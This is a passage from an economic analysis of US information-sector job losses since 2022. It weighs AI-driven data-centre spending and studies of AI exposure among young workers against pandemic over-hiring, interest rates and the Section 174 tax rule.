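None of the three had fewer employees at the end of the year, although together they spent about $67 billion more on capital equipment than the year before. Meta cut about 3,600 people it considered low performers early in 2025 but ended the year with almost 5,000 more staff. Microsoft announced about 6,000 cuts in May 2025, and its headcount in June was the same as a year earlier, though some of the workers being cut may still have been on the payroll. Announced layoffs are a poor guide to how a company's total headcount changes. These companies raised AI spending sharply in 2025 without shrinking their workforces, whatever the reasons for the 2026 layoffs.

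If each job cut saved $250,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, Microsoft would have to cut about 80,000 jobs to pay for one year's increase in capital expenditure, and Oracle about 57,000, in each case around 35 percent of its staff. That saving is a high estimate for both companies, which have many employees outside the United States. Meta would have to cut 132,000 jobs, far more than the number of people it employs. Its employees are unusually well paid, but even if each cut saved $400,000, cutting its entire workforce would not cover the increase.

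A more realistic cut of 10 percent would save Microsoft about $5.7 billion a year, or 9 percent of its 2025 capital expenditure. Meta would save $2 billion, or 3 percent, and Oracle $4 billion, or 19 percent. Meta forecast in January 2026 that it would spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year, and the same cut would cover less than 2 percent of that. Oracle said in December 2025 that it expected to spend about $50 billion in the year to May 2026, of which the cut would cover 8 percent.

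Savings on wages would help Oracle most. Microsoft and Meta could pay for their 2025 investments out of their cash from operations, with tens of billions of dollars left over. Oracle's capital expenditure slightly exceeded its cash from operations, so it had to find money elsewhere as its spending grew. A saving of $4 billion would cover only part of the cost of its data centres, but it would reduce how much Oracle has to borrow.

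Layoffs at these companies also reduce employment in the US information sector by less than the reported totals, because those totals can include jobs abroad. In 2025, about 104,000 of Oracle's employees and 103,000 of Microsoft's worked outside the United States.

### Whether payroll cuts pay for data centres

The comparison is similar for the industry as a whole. Companies' AI-related capital expenditure worldwide will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to Goldman's figures in Lichtenberg's article. In the United States, investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 percent of the country's economic output.

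The information sector's entire wage bill, about $293 billion a year, is less than half of that increase. The jobs the sector lost over the year would have cost employers at most $13 billion in wages, less than 2 percent of the $697 billion.

Announced job cuts in technology give a higher estimate. If employers made all 178,450 cuts and saved $250,000 on each, they would save about $45 billion a year before severance pay, or 4.5 percent of worldwide AI spending. This estimate is probably too high, because companies may not make every cut and will refill some of the jobs.

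Wage savings offset a larger share of equipment spending in a company's reported profits than in its cash. This is because the company deducts the price of equipment from profit gradually over the equipment's useful life, an accounting charge called depreciation. If $1 trillion of equipment lasts five years, depreciation is $200 billion a year, and savings of $45 billion would offset more than a fifth of it. Another $1 trillion of equipment the following year would raise annual depreciation to $400 billion, while the same job cuts would still save $45 billion a year.

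Executives plausibly cut jobs partly because of AI spending. They may want to show investors that they are controlling costs in one part of the business while spending heavily in another. The payroll cuts cannot pay for the data centres, and most of the money comes from existing businesses' cash and from borrowing.

### Where the investment creates jobs

AI investment adds few jobs in the information sector because most of the money goes to other industries. A company that orders a data centre pays builders and electricians, whom official statistics count in construction. It also pays the makers of servers, chips and electrical equipment, which count as manufacturing and often do much of the work abroad. Only the people who run the finished centre are likely to count in the information sector, and a centre employs few of them relative to its cost.

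Goldman estimates that construction employment connected with data centres has grown by 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than it would have by following the broader construction trend. In June, Fortune reported the bank's estimate as 212,000. The latest job figures follow the same pattern. Lichtenberg reports that total US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, while specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs and makers of fabricated metals, computers and electronics added 6,500.

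Goldman arrived at the 319,000 by comparing the exposed parts of construction with construction in general, not by counting people who work on data centres. The estimate can therefore grow because data-centre work is expanding or because other building work is weak. If a data-centre project hires an electrician who would otherwise have wired apartments, the estimate can rise without total jobs increasing.

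Goldman's figures of 319,000 construction jobs and 208,000 layoffs do not show that AI has created a net 111,000 jobs. The layoff figure leaves out people whom companies never hired, and the construction figure may include people who would otherwise have worked on other buildings. The jobs also require different skills and are often in different places, so a laid-off programmer in California cannot easily become an electrician in Louisiana.

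Providers of computing infrastructure, data processing and hosting cut 25,900 jobs in the year to October, although one would most expect new data centres to create work in this industry. The industry also includes people who sell, support and program computing services, and employers can cut these jobs while adding data centres. At the information sector's average pay, 1 percent of the $697 billion would employ about 65,000 people for a year, more than half the number of jobs the sector lost. Companies have chosen to spend the money on equipment and buildings instead, and much of the construction work will end when the buildings are finished.

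## What studies find about AI and employment

Since late 2022, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most, while employment of older workers in the same occupations has held up. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. Even if AI caused all of it, the decline would account for only about 25,000 of the roughly 350,000 jobs that the information sector lost between November 2022 and June 2026.

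The argument that AI lowered the sector's employment has four premises:

1. Employment fell more in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs.
2. The gap opened as AI came into use.
3. Shocks to particular employers do not explain the gap.
4. The effect is large enough to matter for the sector's total.

### How researchers measure AI exposure

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI can do or already does. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For one widely used score, published in 2024, Eloundou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rate each task and checked its ratings against human ones. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average of its tasks'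 ratings. If a programmer's job consisted of four equally important tasks rated 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, its score would be 0.625.

A high exposure score does not mean that a job is in danger. Chief executives are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, along with customer service representatives, accountants and software developers. Telecommunications equipment installers are in the middle fifth, although telecommunications lost more jobs in the past year than any other industry in the information sector.

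Scores of this kind measure what AI could do. The AI company Anthropic measures what people use AI for by matching conversations with its model Claude to the O*NET tasks. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) combines the two approaches in a measure called "observed exposure", which gives more weight to work-related use and to automation. The paper found that AI still covers only a fraction of the tasks it could feasibly do.

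AI cannot replace workers at a company that does not use it. Only about 20 percent of US firms use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Larger firms use it more. In a household survey, more than 40 percent of employed people said they use AI at work.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

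The most detailed evidence on AI exposure and employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. The three Stanford economists followed a fixed set of employers from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a new ADP client's existing workers wouldn't be counted as new jobs. The data cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and the study sorts their occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score.

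Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups therefore ended about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of the study, showed large declines in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth at older ages.

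The losses among young workers barely affect total employment, because 22- to 25-year-olds held only 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample. Employment across all ages rose about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that there is no evidence of widespread job displacement from AI.

Employment of young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI shrank mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. National turnover figures also point to weak hiring more than to layoffs. Base pay changed little with exposure, but the data exclude bonuses and company shares, which are largest in exposed, high-income occupations.

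How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic's data separate automation, in which a user hands a whole task to the AI, from collaboration, in which the two work on it together. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional automation in an occupation. Collaborative use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, since a general slump in office work would not obviously hit the automated occupations hardest.

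### Whether national data show the same gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a larger gap among ADP's clients than in the American Community Survey, a large national household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment growth in the ADP sample was 13 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. In the Census survey, it was only 2 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

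The ADP sample and the Census survey agree much better for the industries closest to the information sector. In professional, information and financial services combined, the difference was 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey, although the survey's figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. Most of the disagreement is in education, health care and public administration.

Government payroll records also show a decline in employment among young workers. These records do not include occupations, so Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau compared combinations of industry and state in *You're (not) Hired* (2026). In the fifth of these combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's introduction. That figure allows for some other differences between the groups. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring.

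Unemployment figures seem to conflict with these findings. In June, Human Resources Director reported that Erika McEntarfer, who headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, had said unemployment was rising fastest among the workers least exposed to AI. In a brief for SIEPR, McEntarfer, Neale Mahoney and Karsen Wahal report that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. They conclude that AI's effect on overall employment is probably small.

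The two increases differ by only 0.08 points. The household survey behind them covers about 14,000 workers in each fifth per month, so the monthly unemployment rate for each fifth has a standard error of about 0.17 points. Quarterly averages are more precise, but still too noisy to show which group fared worse. The figures are good evidence against a large rise in unemployment among exposed workers in particular, but they only weakly suggest that the least exposed workers did worse.

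McEntarfer's finding is also compatible with fewer jobs for young people, because unemployment figures by occupation leave out graduates who have never had a job. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, also pointed out that the most and least exposed workers differ greatly in education (EIG 2025). Graduates usually suffer less in a weak labour market, so a similar rise in unemployment in both groups could be a bad sign for the exposed workers, who are more educated.

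EIG had found a rise of only 0.30 points for the most exposed workers between 2022 and early 2025. The update in the SIEPR brief used the same method, so more than half of the 0.77-point rise it found came after early 2025.

Other studies of the whole workforce have also found little evidence that AI has reduced employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises work by the Budget Lab at Yale, which used the household survey and found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn allowed for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and found the same. Johnston and Makridis, using US data up to 2024, found that employment grew more in sectors with higher exposure.

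These results do not contradict the finding about young workers, who are too few to change the totals much. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found some link between AI exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers. They expected this to have only a slight effect on the national unemployment rate.

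### When the gap opened

AI fits the timing of the fall in employment poorly in 2022 and 2023 and better from 2024 onwards. Unemployment insurance records show that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released that November. People who graduated in 2021 were already less likely to enter these occupations than earlier graduates. The SIEPR brief cites two papers, one of them by Iscenko and Curto Millet, that date the fall in hiring to between March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and the release of ChatGPT.

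Part of the early decline reversed a gain made during the pandemic. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI did relatively well early in the pandemic, when office work continued while many other jobs disappeared. By mid-2020 their employment, relative to that of young workers in the least exposed jobs, was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the first 13 points of the fall erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, and that the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

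The three economists re-examined the timing in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. With the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the earlier declines probably had causes other than AI. By 2024, AI models were much more capable and more companies were using them.

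The information sector had already lost 163,000 jobs by November 2023, more than two-fifths of its total loss by October 2026. AI is an unlikely cause of most of those early losses, so it is hard to blame AI for the whole slump.

The gap for young workers widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. This later widening is harder to attribute to a correction after the pandemic, which should have ended by then. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 percent in those states. But heavy AI use may be more common in states with many technology companies, which had other reasons to cut hiring.

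### Whether employers' own troubles explain the gap

Young people in exposed jobs may have been unlucky in their employers. If software companies over-hired in 2021 and then stopped recruiting, programmers would lose out even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing different jobs at the same company in the same month. For each age group, their model is in essence:

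*log of expected employment = usual size of the job group at that company + the company's situation that month + effect of exposure that month*

If a company cuts its young staff by 20 percent in every kind of job, the second term captures the whole cut and the estimated effect of exposure is zero. The estimate reflects only differences between exposed and unexposed jobs within the company.

By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 7 percent relative to the least exposed fifth at the same companies. For the second most exposed fifth, the relative fall was about 11 percent. When the comparison isn't made within the same companies, the differences are 19 and 16 percentage points. The methods differ in other ways too, but employers' own circumstances probably explain a good part of these larger gaps.

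### How the 2026 results differ from the 2025 paper

The 19 percent figure does not allow for shocks to employers, but the best-known figures from the earlier versions did. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 16 percent. The headline figures were:

| Version | Headline gap | Data up to | Adjusted for employers' shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 13% | July 2025 | Yes |
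| November 2025 | 16% | September 2025 | Yes |
| August 2026 | 19% | June 2026 | No |

The rise from 16 to 19 percent therefore does not measure how much things got worse. The unadjusted gap widened from 15 to 19 percent in eleven months, but part of the adjusted evidence weakened. The August 2025 version included only companies with enough young workers in each exposure group, and found a decline of about 11 percent for the most exposed fifth. With the same restrictions, the 2026 data show a decline of about 5 percent, which is not statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth stayed at 10 to 12 percent.

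The change came partly from better data processing. Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of workers in the ADP records, and the new version fills many of these gaps using the same person's earlier or later records. It also matches job titles to exposure scores better. The unadjusted results changed little, but the comparisons within companies were sensitive to these choices. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, acknowledges this and says that no single study is definitive evidence of AI's effects.

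### Education, remote work and AI adoption

Adjusting for education weakens the result more than adjusting for any other factor tested. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and the adjustment cuts the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a larger sample that starts in 2021, the difference drops from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant.

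It is unclear which figure is closer to AI's effect. If the pandemic harmed students' education and made new graduates less attractive to employers, it is the smaller one, which adjusts for education. But AI may be especially good at work that relies on textbook knowledge, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Education cannot be the whole explanation, because even among occupations with few graduates, young workers' employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed.

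Remote work is another disputed factor. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains the falling share of junior hires in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the ADP data and found the opposite, that AI exposure predicted the decline and remote work added little. The disagreement seems to come from the data, and it is hard to say which source is better.

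The strongest challenge comes from a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which linked surveys of AI use to official records of employment and pay. The 2025 version covered about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 1 percent. The 2026 version found the same weakness among young workers in exposed jobs as in the United States. If AI were replacing young workers, one would expect this weakness to be greater at companies that encouraged the use of AI, but it was not.

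US studies of companies that adopt AI have produced conflicting results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at adopters compared with other companies, while senior employment hardly changed. Ramp, a spending-management company, found that employment at firms grew by 10 percent in the two years after they began paying for AI tools. This does not show that AI created the jobs, because growing companies may be more likely to buy AI and Ramp's customers include an unusually large number of technology firms.

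Together, these studies make it unlikely that shocks to particular employers explain the whole gap, but they leave AI's share of it very uncertain. They also mostly cover other industries. Information made up only about 3 percent of the observations in the ADP sample, and leaving out the information sector and computer systems design reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 19 to 17 points. This strengthens the case that AI affects young workers in general, but the main study provides little direct evidence about the information sector.

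### Cheaper software and the demand for developers

AI can also increase employment in an exposed occupation. If it makes software cheaper to produce, customers may buy so much more that companies need additional developers:

*developers needed = software demanded ÷ software produced per developer*

If AI lets each developer produce 25 percent more, and competition makes companies pass the saving on to customers, software becomes 20 percent cheaper. Companies then need 12 percent fewer developers if customers buy 10 percent more software (1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88), the same number if customers buy 25 percent more, and 12 percent more if customers buy 40 percent more. Economists call the response of demand to price the elasticity of demand, and employment grows if this elasticity is greater than one.

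Exposure scores estimate how much work AI could save, but not how much more work customers would order at a lower price. The savings can be substantial. The SIEPR brief cites an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and a study of several companies that found gains of 10 to 30 percent. Both tested earlier tools, so coding agents, which write and test whole programs with little supervision, could have a much larger effect.

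ADP Research, the research arm of the payroll company ADP, found that the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. AI coding agents cannot have caused that decline, because they spread mainly from 2025 onwards.

The evidence since then is mixed but does not show a collapse:

- Employment in occupations that involve a lot of coding was still growing, though more slowly than before, according to a March 2026 Federal Reserve paper by Crane and Soto cited in the SIEPR brief.
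- Postings for software developers on Indeed grew faster than postings for other occupations in the year to July 2026, the brief also reports, although they had fallen on Dice in the year to early 2026.
- Nonsupervisory employment at software publishers barely changed between November 2025 and October 2026.

Some studies suggest that AI raises demand for some kinds of programming. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites research that links the use of Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI's capabilities and risks, describes a study of freelance work after ChatGPT's release. The study found that demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent, while demand for skills such as writing and translation fell sharply.

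Higher demand for software probably offset at least part of the labour that AI saved, though not necessarily for every worker or industry. Companies that order more software may want experienced developers to direct and check the AI, which would explain why employment grew among older developers while it fell among the youngest. The new jobs may also be at banks, hospitals or factories that can now afford to write their own programs. In that case, total developer employment could grow while the information sector continued to shrink.

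### How many of the sector's lost jobs this could explain

How much the gap for young workers could matter for the information sector depends partly on how many of them work in exposed jobs there. No published figure gives that number, but shares from the ADP sample allow a rough estimate. In November 2022, 7.4 percent of workers in the sample were aged 22 to 25, and about 57 percent of those were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, which is 4.2 percent of all workers in the sample.

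The information sector had 3,115,000 jobs at that time, according to Cloud Y. If it had the same mix of workers, about 131,000 of them were young people in exposed jobs:

*3,115,000 × 0.074 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 25,000 jobs*

By June 2026, the last month in the study, the sector had lost about 352,000 jobs. The young workers' shortfall equals 7 percent of that loss, or 9 percent if the preliminary benchmark revision is correct and the loss was about 265,000.

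Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | Jobs | Share of the 352,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 25,000 | 7% |
| Gap of 9 percent, roughly what remains within companies | 12,000 | 3% |
| All the sector's 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs | 44,000 | 12% |
| Basic estimate plus a 6 percent gap for exposed workers aged 26 to 34 | 50,000 | 14% |

The third row is there because the sector probably has a larger share of exposed jobs than the average employer. The last row assumes that people aged 26 to 34 hold a fifth of the sector's jobs and that two-thirds of those workers are in exposed occupations. The 6 percent is an average of the study's estimates for those ages, which are less certain than its estimates for the youngest workers.

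AI could account for a larger share of the losses in technology industries. Software publishers, data processing, web search and related services had about 1.33 million jobs in November 2022 and had lost between 47,000 and 73,000 of them by October 2026. The basic method gives a shortfall in these industries of about 11,000 young workers in jobs exposed to AI, which could explain roughly a seventh to a quarter of the decline.

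The same gap explains very little of the past year's job losses. It widened by 4 percentage points between July 2025 and June 2026, which corresponds to about 5,000 jobs in the sector. The sector lost 119,000 jobs in the year to October 2026.

The basic estimate could be too high, because it attributes the whole gap to AI. The 19 percent figure also compares exposed workers with peers whose employment grew. Some young people who could not find programming work presumably took less exposed jobs instead, which widens the gap without reducing total employment. The actual fall of 11 percent in exposed jobs would amount to only about 14,000 jobs in the sector.

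The estimate could also be too low, because comparing exposed with unexposed jobs misses anything that affects both. If a company cuts staff in every department to pay for data centres, AI has reduced employment, but the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs does not change. The same is true if a news publisher lays off both reporters and sales staff because people read AI-generated answers instead of visiting its site. For AI to explain the sector's entire loss, such indirect effects would have to be many times larger than the gap for young workers. They would also have to explain job losses among film crews and telephone technicians, whose industries were already shrinking when few companies used AI.

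## Explanations other than AI

Film and telecommunications lost 225,000 of the 381,000 jobs that disappeared from the information sector between November 2022 and October 2026, mostly for reasons specific to those industries. Over-hiring and higher interest rates help explain why technology companies stopped growing in 2022 and 2023, but neither explains why the sector's losses sped up again in 2026. A tax rule on software development probably eliminated some jobs, though far fewer than some press accounts imply. There is little evidence that employers moved many of the jobs to India.

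The causes began at different times and should have affected different industries:

| Cause | Began | Industries it should hit hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of pandemic over-hiring | Second half of 2022 | Software, web search, social networks, hosting |
| Higher interest rates | March 2022 | Start-ups and companies with large debts |
| Slower tax deductions for software development | January 2022, reversed in July 2025 | Software |
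| Strikes and fewer productions | 2022–2023 | Film and television |
| Decline of telephone companies | About 2001 | Telecommunications |
| Work moved abroad | Decades ago, with no clear start | Software, data processing, customer support |

### Over-hiring during the pandemic

Technology companies hired rapidly in 2021 because people were working, shopping and socialising online. Low interest rates made it easy to raise money for growth, according to Lee of Layoffs.fyi, which tracks technology layoffs (S&P Global, 2022). When shops and offices reopened, some of the demand for online services went away. *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve paper, reports that advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta in 2022 (Crane and Soto, 2026). Companies that had hired for continued growth then had more staff than they needed.

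To judge how large the surplus was, one needs an estimate of how many people the sector would have employed without the pandemic. Crane and Soto give these growth rates, in percent a year:

| | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | Since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Information sector | 1.2 | 2.4 | −2.8 |
| Software publishers | 8.8 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
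| Computer systems design | 3.3 | 3.9 | −1.3 |

If the information sector had kept growing by 1.2 percent a year from its 2019 average, it would have had about 2.98 million jobs in November 2022. The actual peak was about 130,000 jobs, or 4 percent, higher. That excess equals a third of the jobs the sector has lost since. Employment fell below the trend around August 2023 and was nearly 400,000 below it in October 2026.

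If the sector needed no growth after 2019, the surplus would be 250,000 jobs. Even on that assumption, employment in October 2026 was about 130,000 below the 2019 average, or about 43,000 below with the preliminary benchmark revision. Film accounts for most of the shortfall in the official series. The other industries together had only 20,000 fewer jobs in October 2026 than in 2019, so a return to their pre-pandemic size could explain their employment level reasonably well.

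Earlier overhiring does not explain the timing of the decline. At the national quit rate of 2 percent a month, about 62,000 people would have left the sector every month in late 2022. If employers had left one in ten of those jobs unfilled, they would have eliminated a surplus of 130,000 workers in under two years and one of 250,000 by about March 2026. Job losses from such a correction should slow and then stop. The sector's losses did slow, to 37,000 jobs in the year to November 2025, but rose to 109,000 in the following year.

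Professional and business services, a related sector, also over-hired, but its employment has grown since a low point in October 2025, according to Wolf Street. Wolf Richter attributes the information sector's decline to a clean-up after over-hiring, and says that "AI kicked in" after that. This sequence is plausible, but Richter does not test it.

Over-hiring is also a poor explanation for which industries lost jobs. Software publishers grew fastest during the pandemic and have lost few jobs since. Telecommunications lost over 100,000 jobs although it had no hiring boom. Data processing and hosting lost jobs, but mostly after October 2025, three years after the boom ended.

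The evidence for a correction is stronger in the industries that employ the most programmers. Crane and Soto grouped industries in which more than a tenth of workers are "coders", people in occupations that rely heavily on programming. They compared the group's growth from 2020 to July 2025 with that of other industries and found that its employment was exactly what its pre-pandemic growth would predict. They consider this consistent with a return to trend after over-hiring.

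That prediction allows for fast-growing industries to slow down, as they generally did after 2020. In October 2022, the group's employment was only about 2 percent above its own earlier trend of 3.8 percent growth a year, and by July 2025 it was about 10 percent below that trend. Crane and Soto warn that employment will fall below their prediction if the slow growth continues. Computer systems design, by far the largest employer of coders, lost another 25,600 jobs in the year to October 2026.

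Hiring corrections can overshoot, but the long decline in employment after the technology stock crash of 2000 does not show that they can last ten years. Print publishing and telephone companies were also losing customers throughout that period.

### Higher interest rates

Technology companies often hire people to build products that will earn money years later. Higher interest rates make those future earnings less valuable. A payment of $1 million due in ten years is worth about $905,000 today at an interest rate of 1 percent, but $558,000 at 6 percent. Start-ups also depend on investors, who have less reason to take risks when safe bonds pay well.

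The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). The Axios article describes *Looking for the Ladder*, a paper in which two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet, argue that these increases explain the fall in hiring that others blame on AI. Google sells AI, so its economists have an interest in this conclusion, but others can check the data behind their argument.

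In a set of 238 million job postings collected by Lightcast, postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT came out that November. Companies could not build their own programs on it until March 2023, and OpenAI did not introduce a version with security guarantees for businesses until August 2023. Almost half of the decline in young workers' employment in software development and customer service, the Stanford study's two main examples, had already taken place by June 2023.

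Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring freeze would look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or laid off for a year. The 22–25 group loses its 25-year-olds, who turn 26, and gains no 22-year-olds, so it shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. Postings for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is consistent with a general freeze.

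Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that employers cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than this ageing effect would explain. They also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree. In those groups, exposed and unexposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new entrants.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether the occupations exposed to AI are also sensitive to interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They regard these industries as especially sensitive to the cost of capital. They also cite a 2020 study by Zens and colleagues, which found that changes in interest rates affect workers more when their tasks are easy to automate.

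Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the data from that study and reached the opposite conclusion. Occupations more exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to interest rates, partly because construction is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for rate sensitivity narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, the data describe how employment responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods, so they may miss what happened to software companies in 2022, when investors suddenly wanted profits instead of growth.

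*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives the interest-rate explanation more support. Workers in AI-exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than others, but they lost most of that advantage from early 2022. The size of the change closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In a model without interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large effect on exposed workers. When the model included a separate response to interest rates for exposed occupations, that effect was no longer statistically significant.

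This does not prove that interest rates were the cause. Rates were close to zero in 2020 and 2021, when office workers could keep their jobs by working from home, and high in 2023, when being able to work from home no longer gave them that advantage. The apparent effect of interest rates may therefore be partly an effect of the pandemic ending. Unemployment insurance claims also leave out graduates who have never had a job, the group for which the evidence of an AI effect is strongest.

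The rise in interest rates fits the first part of the information sector's slump well. Employment peaked eight months after the first increase, a normal delay, and fell fastest in the following year. But the Federal Reserve started cutting rates in September 2024, and the sector's losses nearly tripled in the year to November 2026. Some delayed effects are likely, because telephone and media companies with large debts have to refinance old loans at higher rates as the loans fall due. It would be surprising if these effects were larger in 2026 than the original shock was in 2024.

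*Looking for the Ladder* does not estimate how many jobs the sector lost because of the rate increases. The sector lost 163,000 jobs in the year to November 2023, which is a generous upper limit on the effect of the rate increases that year, since the film strikes and the reversal of over-hiring account for some of the losses.

### The tax treatment of software development

Until 2022, an American company could deduct the full cost of research and development from its taxable income in the year it spent the money. From 2022, Section 174 of the tax code required companies to spread the deduction over several years, and it counted developers' salaries as research costs. A company could deduct 10 percent of the cost of work done in the United States in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four and 10 percent in the sixth. It had to spread the deduction for work done abroad over fifteen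 years.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174* gives an example of how the tax change could hurt a small firm. A software company earns $1 million a year and spends all of it on salaries for five engineers. In 2021 it would have had no taxable profit. In 2022 it could deduct only $100,000 of the salaries, so its taxable profit would have been $900,000. At the corporate tax rate of 21 percent, it would have owed $189,000 with no money left to pay it.

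The extra tax shrinks each year as deductions from earlier years accumulate. If the company's income and salaries stay the same, it owes $147,000 in the second year, $105,000 in the third, and nothing from the sixth year on. The rule therefore has its largest effect on cash in 2022 and 2023. The effect lasts longer for growing companies, because each increase in payroll starts a new six-year delay.

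Many companies did not prepare for the rule because they expected Congress to repeal it before it took effect. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) measures the rule's effect by comparing companies whose 2022 accounting year ended in December with those whose year ended in September, October or November, to which the rule did not yet apply. The share of profits that affected companies paid in tax rose by about 10 percentage points, from an average of 20 percent. These companies cut research spending by about 4.5 percent relative to the others.

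The most research-intensive companies cut research spending by 11.6 percent, or $18 billion in total in the first year. Companies that had trouble raising money reduced research, while those with easier access to finance mostly bought back fewer of their own shares and invested less in buildings and equipment. *Bad breaks*, a policy brief on the same research by Cowx and the two co-authors, reports that companies also employed fewer people in research, but gives no figure.

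The information sector does about a quarter of US research and development, according to Crane and Soto, so its share of the $18 billion would be roughly $4.5 billion. If all of that had been spending on employees who cost $250,000 each, it would equal about 18,000 jobs, or 5 percent of the sector's losses since November 2022. The true number could be lower, because research budgets also pay for equipment and staff abroad, or higher, because the study covers only publicly listed companies and leaves out start-ups.

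The effect could be close to zero. Crane and Soto cite a study by Du and Li that covered more companies over a longer period and found no fall in in-house research. There is little evidence for or against an effect on jobs.

Some accounts claim a far larger effect. Quartz reported that half a million technology workers lost their jobs after the rule took effect, and quoted a former Senate lawyer, now at a tax consulting firm, who said it had harmed hiring. The job losses did follow the rule, but interest rates rose and pandemic demand faded at the same time. Even if companies had made the entire $18 billion cut by dismissing workers who cost $250,000 each, they would have eliminated 72,000 jobs across all industries, about a seventh of the half million.

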